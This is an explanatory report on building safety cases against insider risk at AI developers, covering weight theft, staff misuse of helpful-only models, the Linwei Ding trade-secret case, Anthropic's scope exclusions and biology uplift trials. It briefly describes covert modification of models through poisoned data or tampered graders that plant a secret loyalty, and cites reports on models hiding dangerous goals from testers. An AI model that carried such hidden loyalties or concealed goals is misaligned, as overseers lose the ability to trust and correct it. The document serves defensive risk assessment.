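# Evidence for safety cases about insider risk at AI developers

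## What a safety case is and who the insiders are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, usually before a large decision such as whether to build something or switch it on. In the past few years AI developers and governments have started to use the method for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Most of that work concerns what a model might do by itself or what the public might do with it. A developer's own people pose a separate problem because some of them can copy a model, use it without its safeguards or alter it. A safety case about insider risk is the developer's argument that they will not do these things, or that they would fail or do little harm if they tried.

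The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 contains a widely used definition of a safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes in its own plans for AI. It defines a safety case as an argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. A safety case therefore has three parts: the claim the developer wants the reader to accept, the evidence, which consists of tests and records, and the argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

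Suppose two parents are deciding whether their nine-year-old may walk to school alone. Their claim is that she can do so safely on school mornings by one route. They argue that the serious danger is traffic, that the route crosses only one busy road, that a warden stands at the crossing from eight until nine, and that the girl always waits for the warden. Their evidence is the council's timetable and two weeks of following her at a distance. A sceptical grandmother can challenge each part of the case separately. She might know that the warden has Fridays off, which undermines some of the evidence, or that the river path floods, a danger the argument left out. She can't object that the case leaves out the walk home in December, because the parents only made a claim about the morning walk.

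*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats that last element, the scope, as a separate component, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. An objective can be a number. In the paper's illustration, the developer calls a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million a year. The paper also places the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. To do that, the developer has to argue that the risk is small enough. A list of good practices that the company followed is not a safety case unless it comes with an explanation of why following them makes the risk that small.

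The method grew out of dissatisfaction with such lists. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies used to assure safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies no reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Some engineers also criticize safety cases, arguing that adequate ones are so hard to write and review that the documents mostly produce false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. This weak support is a reason to judge any particular case by its evidence and not by its format.

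AISI expects AI developers to support a safety case with a combination of experimental results, conceptual and mathematical arguments, the failure of a well-motivated red team (people whose job is to attack the safeguards), and facts about the organisation. A case about a model's abilities can rest largely on experiments, but a case about staff depends much more on organisational facts, such as who holds which permissions, who checks whom, and what happened the last time someone broke a rule. AISI cautions that a red team's failure is reassuring only if there is separate reason to think its members were capable and really tried. Similarly, the fact that a company has never caught a thief is evidence that nobody has stolen from it only if the company would have caught someone who did.

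### Insiders

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word far more narrowly, for "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, has used both senses. For years it reserved the word for people who exploit their access or intend to, but in 2023 it adopted a definition under which, as Martin and Mercer remark, literally everyone is an insider.

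The wide sense of "insider" suits a safety case better because a developer can count the people who have access to a model, but not the traitors among them, who are hard to identify. An insider is therefore anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, models or premises, and calling someone an insider does not imply wrongdoing. Whether the term includes contractors and vendors' staff depends on what the developer writes into the case, so this is one of the first things to check.

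Insiders can cause harm through malice, carelessness or coercion. Malicious insiders intend the harm, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* mentions personal gain and retaliation as motives. Careless insiders make mistakes that an outsider can exploit, without meaning any harm. Coerced insiders act because somebody has threatened them or people close to them. The Cipher Brief, a security trade publication, counts people who act to protect themselves from harm as malicious, but it is useful for a safety case to treat them separately, because a check for debts or grudges that might identify a would-be thief would miss a loyal engineer whose family is threatened later. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive transfer offers some protection in all three cases, since it does not depend on why the first person asked.

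The most dangerous insiders often have outside backing. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* has a category for collusion, in which criminals recruit one or more employees for fraud, espionage or the theft of intellectual property. Martin and Mercer think that insiders could do the most harm when a capable outside party, such as organised crime or a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs them.

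Access at an AI developer extends well beyond the research staff. Researchers train models and run experiments on them. Infrastructure engineers keep the computing clusters running and may need broader permissions than the researchers to do it. Security staff administer those permissions and read the logs. Executives may never touch the code, but they can order that someone be given access, waive a rule, or dismiss the person who enforces it.

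Other insiders are not employees of the developer. Contractors may test models before release. Workers at data-labelling vendors write and grade the examples from which a model learns, and employees of cloud and data-centre companies maintain the machines that hold it. CISA treats contractors and vendors as a separate type of insider threat because they have some access to an organisation's systems or people without being formal members of it. Martin and Mercer point out that many technology companies give the fine-tuning of AI systems (further training that adjusts behaviour) to poorly paid gig workers whose values the companies hardly know. A developer that vets only its employees therefore misses people who directly shape its models, although low pay does not make those people saboteurs.

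Some authors also call AI models insiders. Martin and Mercer say that their definition works equally well if "person" is replaced with "entity". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, go further and argue that a model with authorised access and the ability to take harmful actions poses an insider risk functionally indistinguishable from a human one. They use US government definitions under which an insider can do harm unwittingly, which avoids the question of whether a model has intentions. The parallel is useful to people who guard government networks. But the evidence about models differs from the evidence about people, because a developer can run copies of a model through thousands of staged temptations and inspect the results, which it can't do with an employee. Here, "insiders" means people, and AI models are treated as things that people steal,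 use or corrupt.

### Theft, misuse and covert modification

Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers kept in files. Anyone who copies the files has the model and can run it elsewhere without the developer's knowledge. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats theft of the weights as one of three broad harms. Unlike the other two, theft takes the model entirely out of the developer's control. The thief can train away the safety measures, use the model to speed up a rival research programme, or misuse it on a large scale, and the developer cannot recall it.

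The second harm is misuse, which doesn't require taking anything out of the company. An employee might use a powerful model to help develop a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. This risk differs from the risk from ordinary customers because staff may have access to helpful-only models, versions without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers have a good reason to keep such versions, because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols, and that version would give a malicious employee the same help.

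The third risk is covert modification. Someone with access to training could poison the data, tamper with the tests used to decide whether a model is safe, or corrupt the code and automated graders in the training process. The resulting model might be worse at safety research, or it might have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes could compound as each generation of models helps to produce the next, and that developers may find them hard to detect. Theft leaves the original model intact, but after a successful modification the developer itself keeps using the corrupted model and may pass it on to millions of customers.

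Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why an unreleased model can be more dangerous than one on public sale, even though far more people can use the public one. The unreleased model is usually more capable. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The gap is not always long. For GPT-5, the only period on record is three weeks of outside testing, though internal use may have started earlier. An internal model may also have access to the developer's code, training systems and security controls, and the employee who works with it benefits from that access. Outsiders have also had little chance to examine it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 observed that very little is publicly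 known about internal deployments.

The gap between the models insiders can use and those the public can use could grow, because a developer whose model speeds up AI research has a motive to keep it from competitors. Delaney and colleagues think an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder, so they focus on people who already have access.

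### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, illustrates theft by an AI insider, though the stolen material was not a model. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a US Department of Justice statement of January 2026, describes the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The material described the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China, and by early 2023 he was founding one of his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

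According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company, and that he arranged for Google's badge records to show him at the office while he was in China promoting his own firm. If so, two of the records an employer would naturally rely on, staff declarations and entry logs, were false.

A grand jury indicted Linwei Ding in March 2024, and on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), striking all seven espionage counts and leaving the seven trade-secret counts in place (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day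 less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and said that the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the restitution at nearly $190,000.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, the Associated Press reported on 20 October in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four connected firms.

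According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the defence argued at Ding's trial that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury did not accept this as an excuse, but if it is even roughly right, a great many other people could have taken the same files. The judge partially acquitted Ding, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had failed to prove this even with his files, his pitches to investors and his application to a Chinese talent programme. An employer who wants to assess motives in advance will nearly always have less evidence. This one case cannot show how common such thefts are, since only people who are caught reach court.

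### What the published reports leave out

No developer's public safety case about its own staff is available to compare with the Ding case. The closest documents are Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models. Anthropic (2025) is a pilot, mainly about the model Claude Opus 4, with an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic followed it in 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Both are structured like safety cases. In the later report, Anthropic gives evidence for each of four claims, one of which is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

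Both reports also set the same limit. Anthropic excludes "threat models where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", a legitimate choice of scope that it states on the first pages. But one of Anthropic's arguments for Opus 4.6 is that the previous model was widely used without signs of dangerous goals, and that the new one comes from similar training. Anthropic notes that deliberate sabotage of training could invalidate this inference, and that it cannot definitively rule such sabotage out. The argument about the model therefore depends in part on an argument about the staff, which neither report contains. Delaney and colleagues propose to fill this gap by asking what an insider could do with a model, what they can access, and what might lead them to try. They say their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice.

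## Stating the claim and building the argument

A developer that sets out to write the missing argument about its own staff has to settle the claim first, because the claim determines which evidence matters. Suppose a company writes, "We maintain robust safeguards against insider threats to our models." An employee could leave with the weights tomorrow and the company could still defend the sentence, since robust safeguards sometimes fail. It is also unclear which harm, which people and which months the company has in mind. A reviewer could do more with this version:

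> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the chance that an employee or contractor copies the full weights of Model A to a machine outside the company's control is below one in a thousand, excluding anyone helped by a foreign intelligence service.

To state the claim in a safety case about insider risk, an AI developer has to choose a harm, a group of people, a strength of adversary, a period and a level of risk.

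Theft, misuse and covert modification need separate claims because a safeguard can be strong evidence about one and worthless for another. A cap on how fast data can leave the network makes it hard to steal a file of several terabytes, but it doesn't stop an employee from asking the model for help with an attack. A claim about a single harm also needs precise wording. If it covers only "the full weights of Model A", it leaves out last year's model, which may still be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues want developers to also report who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models.

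### Which insiders the claim covers

A company can greatly narrow its claim by choosing which people it covers, and readers may not notice. For example, Anthropic protects the weights of its more capable models to a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Risk Report* (February 2026), published under its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's public rules for managing catastrophic risk), says that this standard is meant to stop non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", and that sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

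Anthropic's claim excludes sophisticated insiders, whom a footnote defines as insiders who have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on permissions rather than skill, so it includes an average engineer who maintains those servers but not a brilliant hacker in the marketing department. The claim therefore covers only insiders who would have to break into the systems first.

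In another appendix of the same report, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders "or insiders who have persistent access", but doesn't mention people who can request access. Under that wording, an engineer who can get access for an afternoon by asking might be in scope. A safety case needs a single definition of the insiders it excludes, preferably with the number of people who meet it.

Several of the controls that Anthropic lists would still hinder the excluded insiders, including a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls are sufficient, and it says that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far. This is more useful to a regulator than a vague assurance, but it means that Anthropic offers no argument for the hardest part of the problem.

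It is also unclear whether the excluded group includes people at other companies. Anthropic's models run on cloud providers' machines, and Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its providers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded sophisticated insiders, in nearly the same words as the later footnote. If staff and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are outsiders, Anthropic had promised to stop them from stealing the weights, which Habryka doubted it could do. If they are insiders, the exclusion covers 2,000 to 3,000 people by his estimate, rather than the 50 to 100 that he and others he had asked had understood it to cover.

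Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company makes no exception for cloud environments. A colleague at first called Habryka's scenario out of scope, citing CISA's broad definition of an insider. He then explained that he took the exclusion to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom he thought worked at Anthropic. On his reading, a cloud worker who can touch the machine but has no authority over the weights was in scope, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against such a person. He could not explain why the policy referred to access to "systems". Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its cloud hardware so that none of its own staff can read a customer's data, and that an independent security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that data-centre hardware has a poor record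 against people with unlimited physical access.

The technical disagreement is hard to judge from outside, but the drafting problem is easier to see, because attentive readers of the same footnote came away with numbers that differ at least twentyfold. A table of how many people at each employer can access the weights would have cleared up most of the confusion.

Anthropic has kept the exclusion since then. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope in its second Risk Report and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. The commentary doesn't mention data-centre staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers the safety levels in an appendix of notes. Anthropic had found the fixed lists of controls in earlier editions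 too rigid.

### How strong an adversary

An insider may have help, and the claim should include a limit on how much. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research institute RAND, contains a convenient scale. It grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who attack opportunistically
3. cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
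4. the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence services
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions

RAND places insiders at the third security level, which is reasonable for a disgruntled engineer acting alone. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same engineer, the company needs security at the fourth or fifth level to stop him. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, including through "insider compromise", so it corresponds roughly to the third level but doesn't cover the best-placed insiders.

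A company can't observe whether a limit of this kind applies. The judge in Linwei Ding's case found too little evidence that he meant to help a government when he uploaded Google's files. A claim at RAND's third level would cover someone like him but not an otherwise identical engineer with a foreign handler, and the two might look the same to the company for months. A developer can reasonably say that its safeguards would not stop a foreign service, but it shouldn't treat the people a foreign service might recruit as a separate group that it can count and exclude.

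### How long, and how much risk

The claim should cover a short period because staff change jobs and the company trains stronger models. Delaney and colleagues suggest quarterly reports, plus an updated safety case within 14 days if a change or an incident invalidates the old one. By that standard, the six months in the sample claim are rather long. The company also can't declare the claim true on 1 July, because a theft may come to light long afterwards, and Ding's uploads, for example, went on for about eleven months.

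The level of risk is the hardest element to choose. Suppose the company adopts the illustrative threshold of Buhl and colleagues, a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. Suppose it also guesses that one theft in a thousand would lead to such an event. It could then tolerate a one in ten thousand chance of theft per year. If 200 people can access the weights, the average chance per person has to stay below one in two million per year.

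No personnel record could support that figure. A company that had employed 200 such people for ten years without a theft would have 2,000 person-years of experience. By the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), this would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 700 per person per year, and only if the company would have noticed every theft. Any much smaller number has to come from judgement about the safeguards, as does the one in a thousand in the sample claim. Anthropic instead uses phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which at least avoid false precision.

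The company should write down the level, whether it is a number or a phrase, before it gathers the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a developer that only has to convince itself can always do so if the decision matters enough to it. He was criticising Anthropic's policy as a whole, but the objection is especially strong for a case about insider risk, because the people who write the case are among its subjects. Fixing the level in advance and having a reviewer who can reject the case would answer part of the objection.

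The company also has to decide what to measure the risk against. Delaney and colleagues favour marginal risk, the amount that internal use of a model adds to the risk from publicly available AI systems and other tools. Absolute risk is the total. In its February report, Anthropic assesses both, though it uses "absolute" unusually, to mean the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Its older policy, version 2.2, was stricter on paper. In it, Anthropic described a commitment to measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy also obliged Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time.

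The case for the marginal standard is that a company controls only its own contribution to risk, and the total may already be too high because of others. But every company can use this standard at once. If ten developers guard equally dangerous models equally badly, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, since a thief could steal another developer's model instead. Anthropic's industry-wide estimate accounts for this because it covers the case where every developer behaves the same way.

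The right standard depends partly on the harm. The marginal standard makes good sense for misuse, since an employee who can get equally good help from a public chatbot gains nothing dangerous from the internal model. It makes some sense for theft, where the added risk depends on how much better the stolen model is than those anyone can download. It makes almost no sense for covert modification, because if somebody has given a developer's main model a secret loyalty, other companies' models don't protect the customers who rely on this one.

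British safety regulation uses a further test, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends for frontier AI. A company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So if 200 people can access a company's model weights and 40 would be enough, the company should cut the list even if its risk is already below the threshold. The paper also argues that the test helps with catastrophes so severe that any probability of them looks intolerable. This is less convincing, since almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate to the end of humanity. But for ordinary decisions about permissions, the test usefully supplements a threshold because it gives the company a reason to keep reducing risk after the threshold is met.

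### Means, motive and opportunity

Once the company has its claim, it needs an argument for it. Delaney and colleagues use three factors from forthcoming work by METR. Means are the skills and tools to do the harm, including the ability to hide it. Motive is the inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the safeguards. These factors are also called capability, incentive and access.

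To cause harm, an insider needs means, motive and opportunity. If a company could prove that nobody on its staff had the means, for example, it wouldn't need evidence about motive or opportunity. In practice, a company never has such proof for any of the three, only an incomplete argument for each. Delaney and colleagues ask developers for evidence on all three, so that the case doesn't fail when new evidence undermines one of the arguments.

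These arguments also weaken at different rates. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken soonest, because models keep improving. The tests of those capabilities can also become less informative. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability. Arguments about opportunity hold up best when somebody regularly attacks the controls, since controls can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues think arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run.

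That prediction fits AI models better than it fits people. It rests on the reasoning that very capable models may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm, so relying on controls alone would be fragile. An employee's access doesn't have to grow in this way, because the company can reduce it. Motives are also harder to establish in people. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are difficult to catch.

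The temptation to steal model weights may also be growing. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes easier routes to a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly and making it harder to train a copy on the model's outputs. So for years, the argument about human insiders will probably have to rely mainly on evidence about opportunity, with evidence about motive as a supplement.

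### Why the odds do not multiply

A company can estimate how many employees have all three factors by multiplying the proportions, but only if the factors are independent. For example, in a company with 1,000 employees, 100 might have the skill to steal a model, 50 access to the weights and 10 a motive. Multiplying 10% by 5% by 1% gives an expected 0.05 employees with all three, so roughly one such company in twenty would have a potential thief on its staff.

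The traits aren't independent. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will look for somebody among the 50 employees who have access, then supply the motive through money, ideology or threats. If the person lacks the skill, the service can supply that too, or send instructions. A single successful recruitment gives the company one person with all three traits, which is twenty times the number from the multiplication. Delaney and colleagues don't discuss the arithmetic, but they say that an argument about opportunity must account for insiders who work with well-resourced outsiders.

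The dependence can also arise without outside help. Skill and access go together in every AI company because the company gives access to the engineers who know how to handle the weights. Conversely, if a company vets the 50 much more strictly than everybody else, fewer of them may be motivated than chance would predict. The true number might then be lower than 0.05, but the company would need evidence that the vetting works.

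If the company doesn't know how the traits overlap, it can say only that the number of people with all three is between zero and ten, the size of the smallest group. Even that range assumes that the number of motivated people stays at ten, and a recruiter would try to raise it. If a safety case multiplies three small probabilities, the company should therefore also argue that the traits are independent, or else estimate each probability among people who already have the other traits. For example, it could ask how likely a recruited engineer with access would be to succeed, which hired testers can help to answer.

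### An argument tree for stolen weights

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The table below shows a small tree for the sample claim about Model A. Its last column lists findings that would defeat each sub-claim. The company should write these down before it looks for them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
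|---|---|---|
| A thief could do little with the weights (means) | The hardware the model needs, and how easily people can rent or borrow it | A plausible buyer or backer who owns enough hardware |
| Only 40 named people can reach the weights (opportunity) | Permission records for every system that holds a copy, checked against the staff list | A working account that belongs to nobody on the list, or a copy on a system that the records omit |
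| None of the 40 can copy the weights out alone (opportunity) | Settings that enforce two-person authorisation, and attempts by testers with the same permissions as staff | One tester who succeeds alone, or an emergency exemption that staff use routinely |
| Security staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it (opportunity) | Staged attempts, with the time until somebody intervened | A staged transfer that finishes before anybody responds |
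| The 40 have no strong reason to steal, and the company would learn if that changed (motive) | Vetting, records of broken rules, and a confidential channel for people under pressure | An employee on the list who hid a rival business or a threat for months |

The company still has to explain how the rows combine. If the list of 40 is complete and none of them can copy the weights alone, a theft requires two people to cooperate or one to deceive the other. The staged attempts matter most when this arrangement fails, because they indicate whether anyone would catch the thief taking the weights out. The evidence about motive lowers the expected number of attempts, including joint ones, but it would not be enough to support the claim if testers had shown that one person can take the weights.

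The row about means contributes very little to a case about theft. It might be the strongest row in a case about misuse, since the company can measure how much a model helps somebody with a dangerous task. But the skill needed for theft is moving large files between computers, which infrastructure engineers do for a living, and a backer can provide the hardware. The company might as well concede that insiders have the means. Delaney and colleagues accept that a developer may leave out a type of evidence as long as it explains why that evidence would be uninformative.

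Defeating findings differ in their effect on the case. If the company finds an unknown account, it can close the account, search the logs and repair the argument within days. But if a tester working alone gets the weights out, that defeats the top claim for the whole time that the weakness existed, because a real thief may have found it first.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. They criticise one published argument that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. The tree above could easily have the same fault. Permission records support the claim about 40 people only if every copy of the weights is on a system that the records cover, and that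 condition needs its own argument.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests on the finished engine are one part of the argument. In the AI literature, they say, a developer typically tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. Waiting until then would be a serious mistake for insider risk, because employees may already have had the model for weeks or months. The case has to start before training, when the company can still decide how many copies of the weights will exist and who will need them. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they guard against it, which here means avoiding unnecessary copies.

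Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments from organisational culture matter only for weaker systems. They think more capable systems have a greater need for a safe organisation around them, which is surely right where the danger comes from the organisation's own members. They also want a named owner for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has done what it can. In the sample claim, this includes the risk from every employee whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit, so a particular executive should have to sign for it.

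This is a strong criticism, but it is about method. The paper doesn't present a case in which a badly built argument led to harm, and its worked example covers deceptive models and weapons-related capabilities, not staff. Its argument from precedent is harder to dismiss. Advocates of AI safety cases cite the record of nuclear plants and aircraft, but that record doesn't support them if developers leave out the practices those industries follow.

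A developer that copied those practices faithfully would still have a problem, because insider risk is a matter of security as much as safety. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that attempts to join them have met practical difficulties. Unlike a bird that flies into an engine, an employee may know which controls the testers tried, and may even have helped to write the tree. The company therefore can't assume that its controls will keep failing at last year's rate, and it needs reviewers who think like the person it is trying to stop.

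## Evidence about capability

The argument tree for Model A gives almost no weight to means, since the engineers who run a developer's servers already know how to move large files. The developer may have a better argument about means for other harms. To make it, the developer has to establish what an insider can already do and, separately, the internal model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with tools already available to anyone.

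### What staff can already do

Many employees also have the skills needed for covert modification, because their ordinary work requires the same skills. For example, some engineers write automated graders, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A developer can't plausibly argue that such an engineer is incapable of writing a bad one. It might argue that she couldn't hide the change, but that depends on how well her colleagues review code, which is evidence about opportunity rather than capability. It is more plausible that a recruiter who has never used a command line lacks the skill, but this argument holds only while the models on the company's network can't supply it.

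A safety case about insiders using a model to develop weapons depends mainly on uplift, because most people who can train a language model couldn't grow a virus. The exception is the experts whom developers bring in to look for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company's tests used biologists and chemists with PhDs, and biological defence specialists from Anthropic and the consultancy Deloitte. Participants in the biology tests generally worked with a helpful-only version of the model, so they had both the relevant knowledge and an unguarded model. A developer that describes its insiders as software engineers with no biological training leaves out these experts, who matter most to the case.

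### A laboratory trial with novices

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or ordinary tools, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Participants received laboratory training only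 in safety.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to establish that AI gives no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the tasks turned out to be far harder. At the success rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

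The success rate with AI in the trial was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. A developer that wants to show that uplift is small should decide beforehand how large an increase it could tolerate, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. This trial would support a claim that AI less than triples a novice's chance of success, but not a claim that AI raises it by less than half.

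Most of the other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed significance, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit. An unplanned analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but this one is a better guide here than the bare comparison of four people with five.

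A developer would learn little about its own staff even from a much larger trial of this design. Most of the participants were undergraduates. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and the heavier users did no better at growing cells than the lighter ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may fail to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right next question. A developer's staff know how to get good work out of models, and the biologists among them can also catch errors. The trial is more informative about manual skill, since a programmer at a laboratory bench would probably struggle much as the students did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

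The control group is also wrong for a case about insiders. The trial compared public AI models with the internet, but an employee can already use the public models. The developer needs to know the marginal risk, which is what the internal model adds to the public ones. Anthropic's virology trial with the helpful-only Mythos Preview had more suitable control groups. According to Delaney and colleagues, one used Opus 4.6 and the other used no AI.

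### Experts with newer models

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with people much more like the insiders of concern, but with very few of them. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, though groups this small can't yield a precise figure.

In another exercise, six teams planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in language models for 16 hours. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, yet two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist ones. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considers this exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace rare expertise.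 But no team worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate, not a measurement. With only six teams, it is also possible that the generalists were just better at the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because Anthropic tested a newer model with more skilled people, who wrote plans and did not have to keep cells alive. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work, and in a further trial about catastrophic scenarios, all five teams produced plans with critical gaps. The evidence for uplift is therefore much better for planning than for production. But in a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer. Given its conclusion, Anthropic can't claim that Mythos 5 would give an expert insider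 negligible help, and a competitor with a comparable model would need strong evidence to claim this about its own.

### Why a verdict below a threshold is not enough

Anthropic sums up such findings with two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known types of these weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

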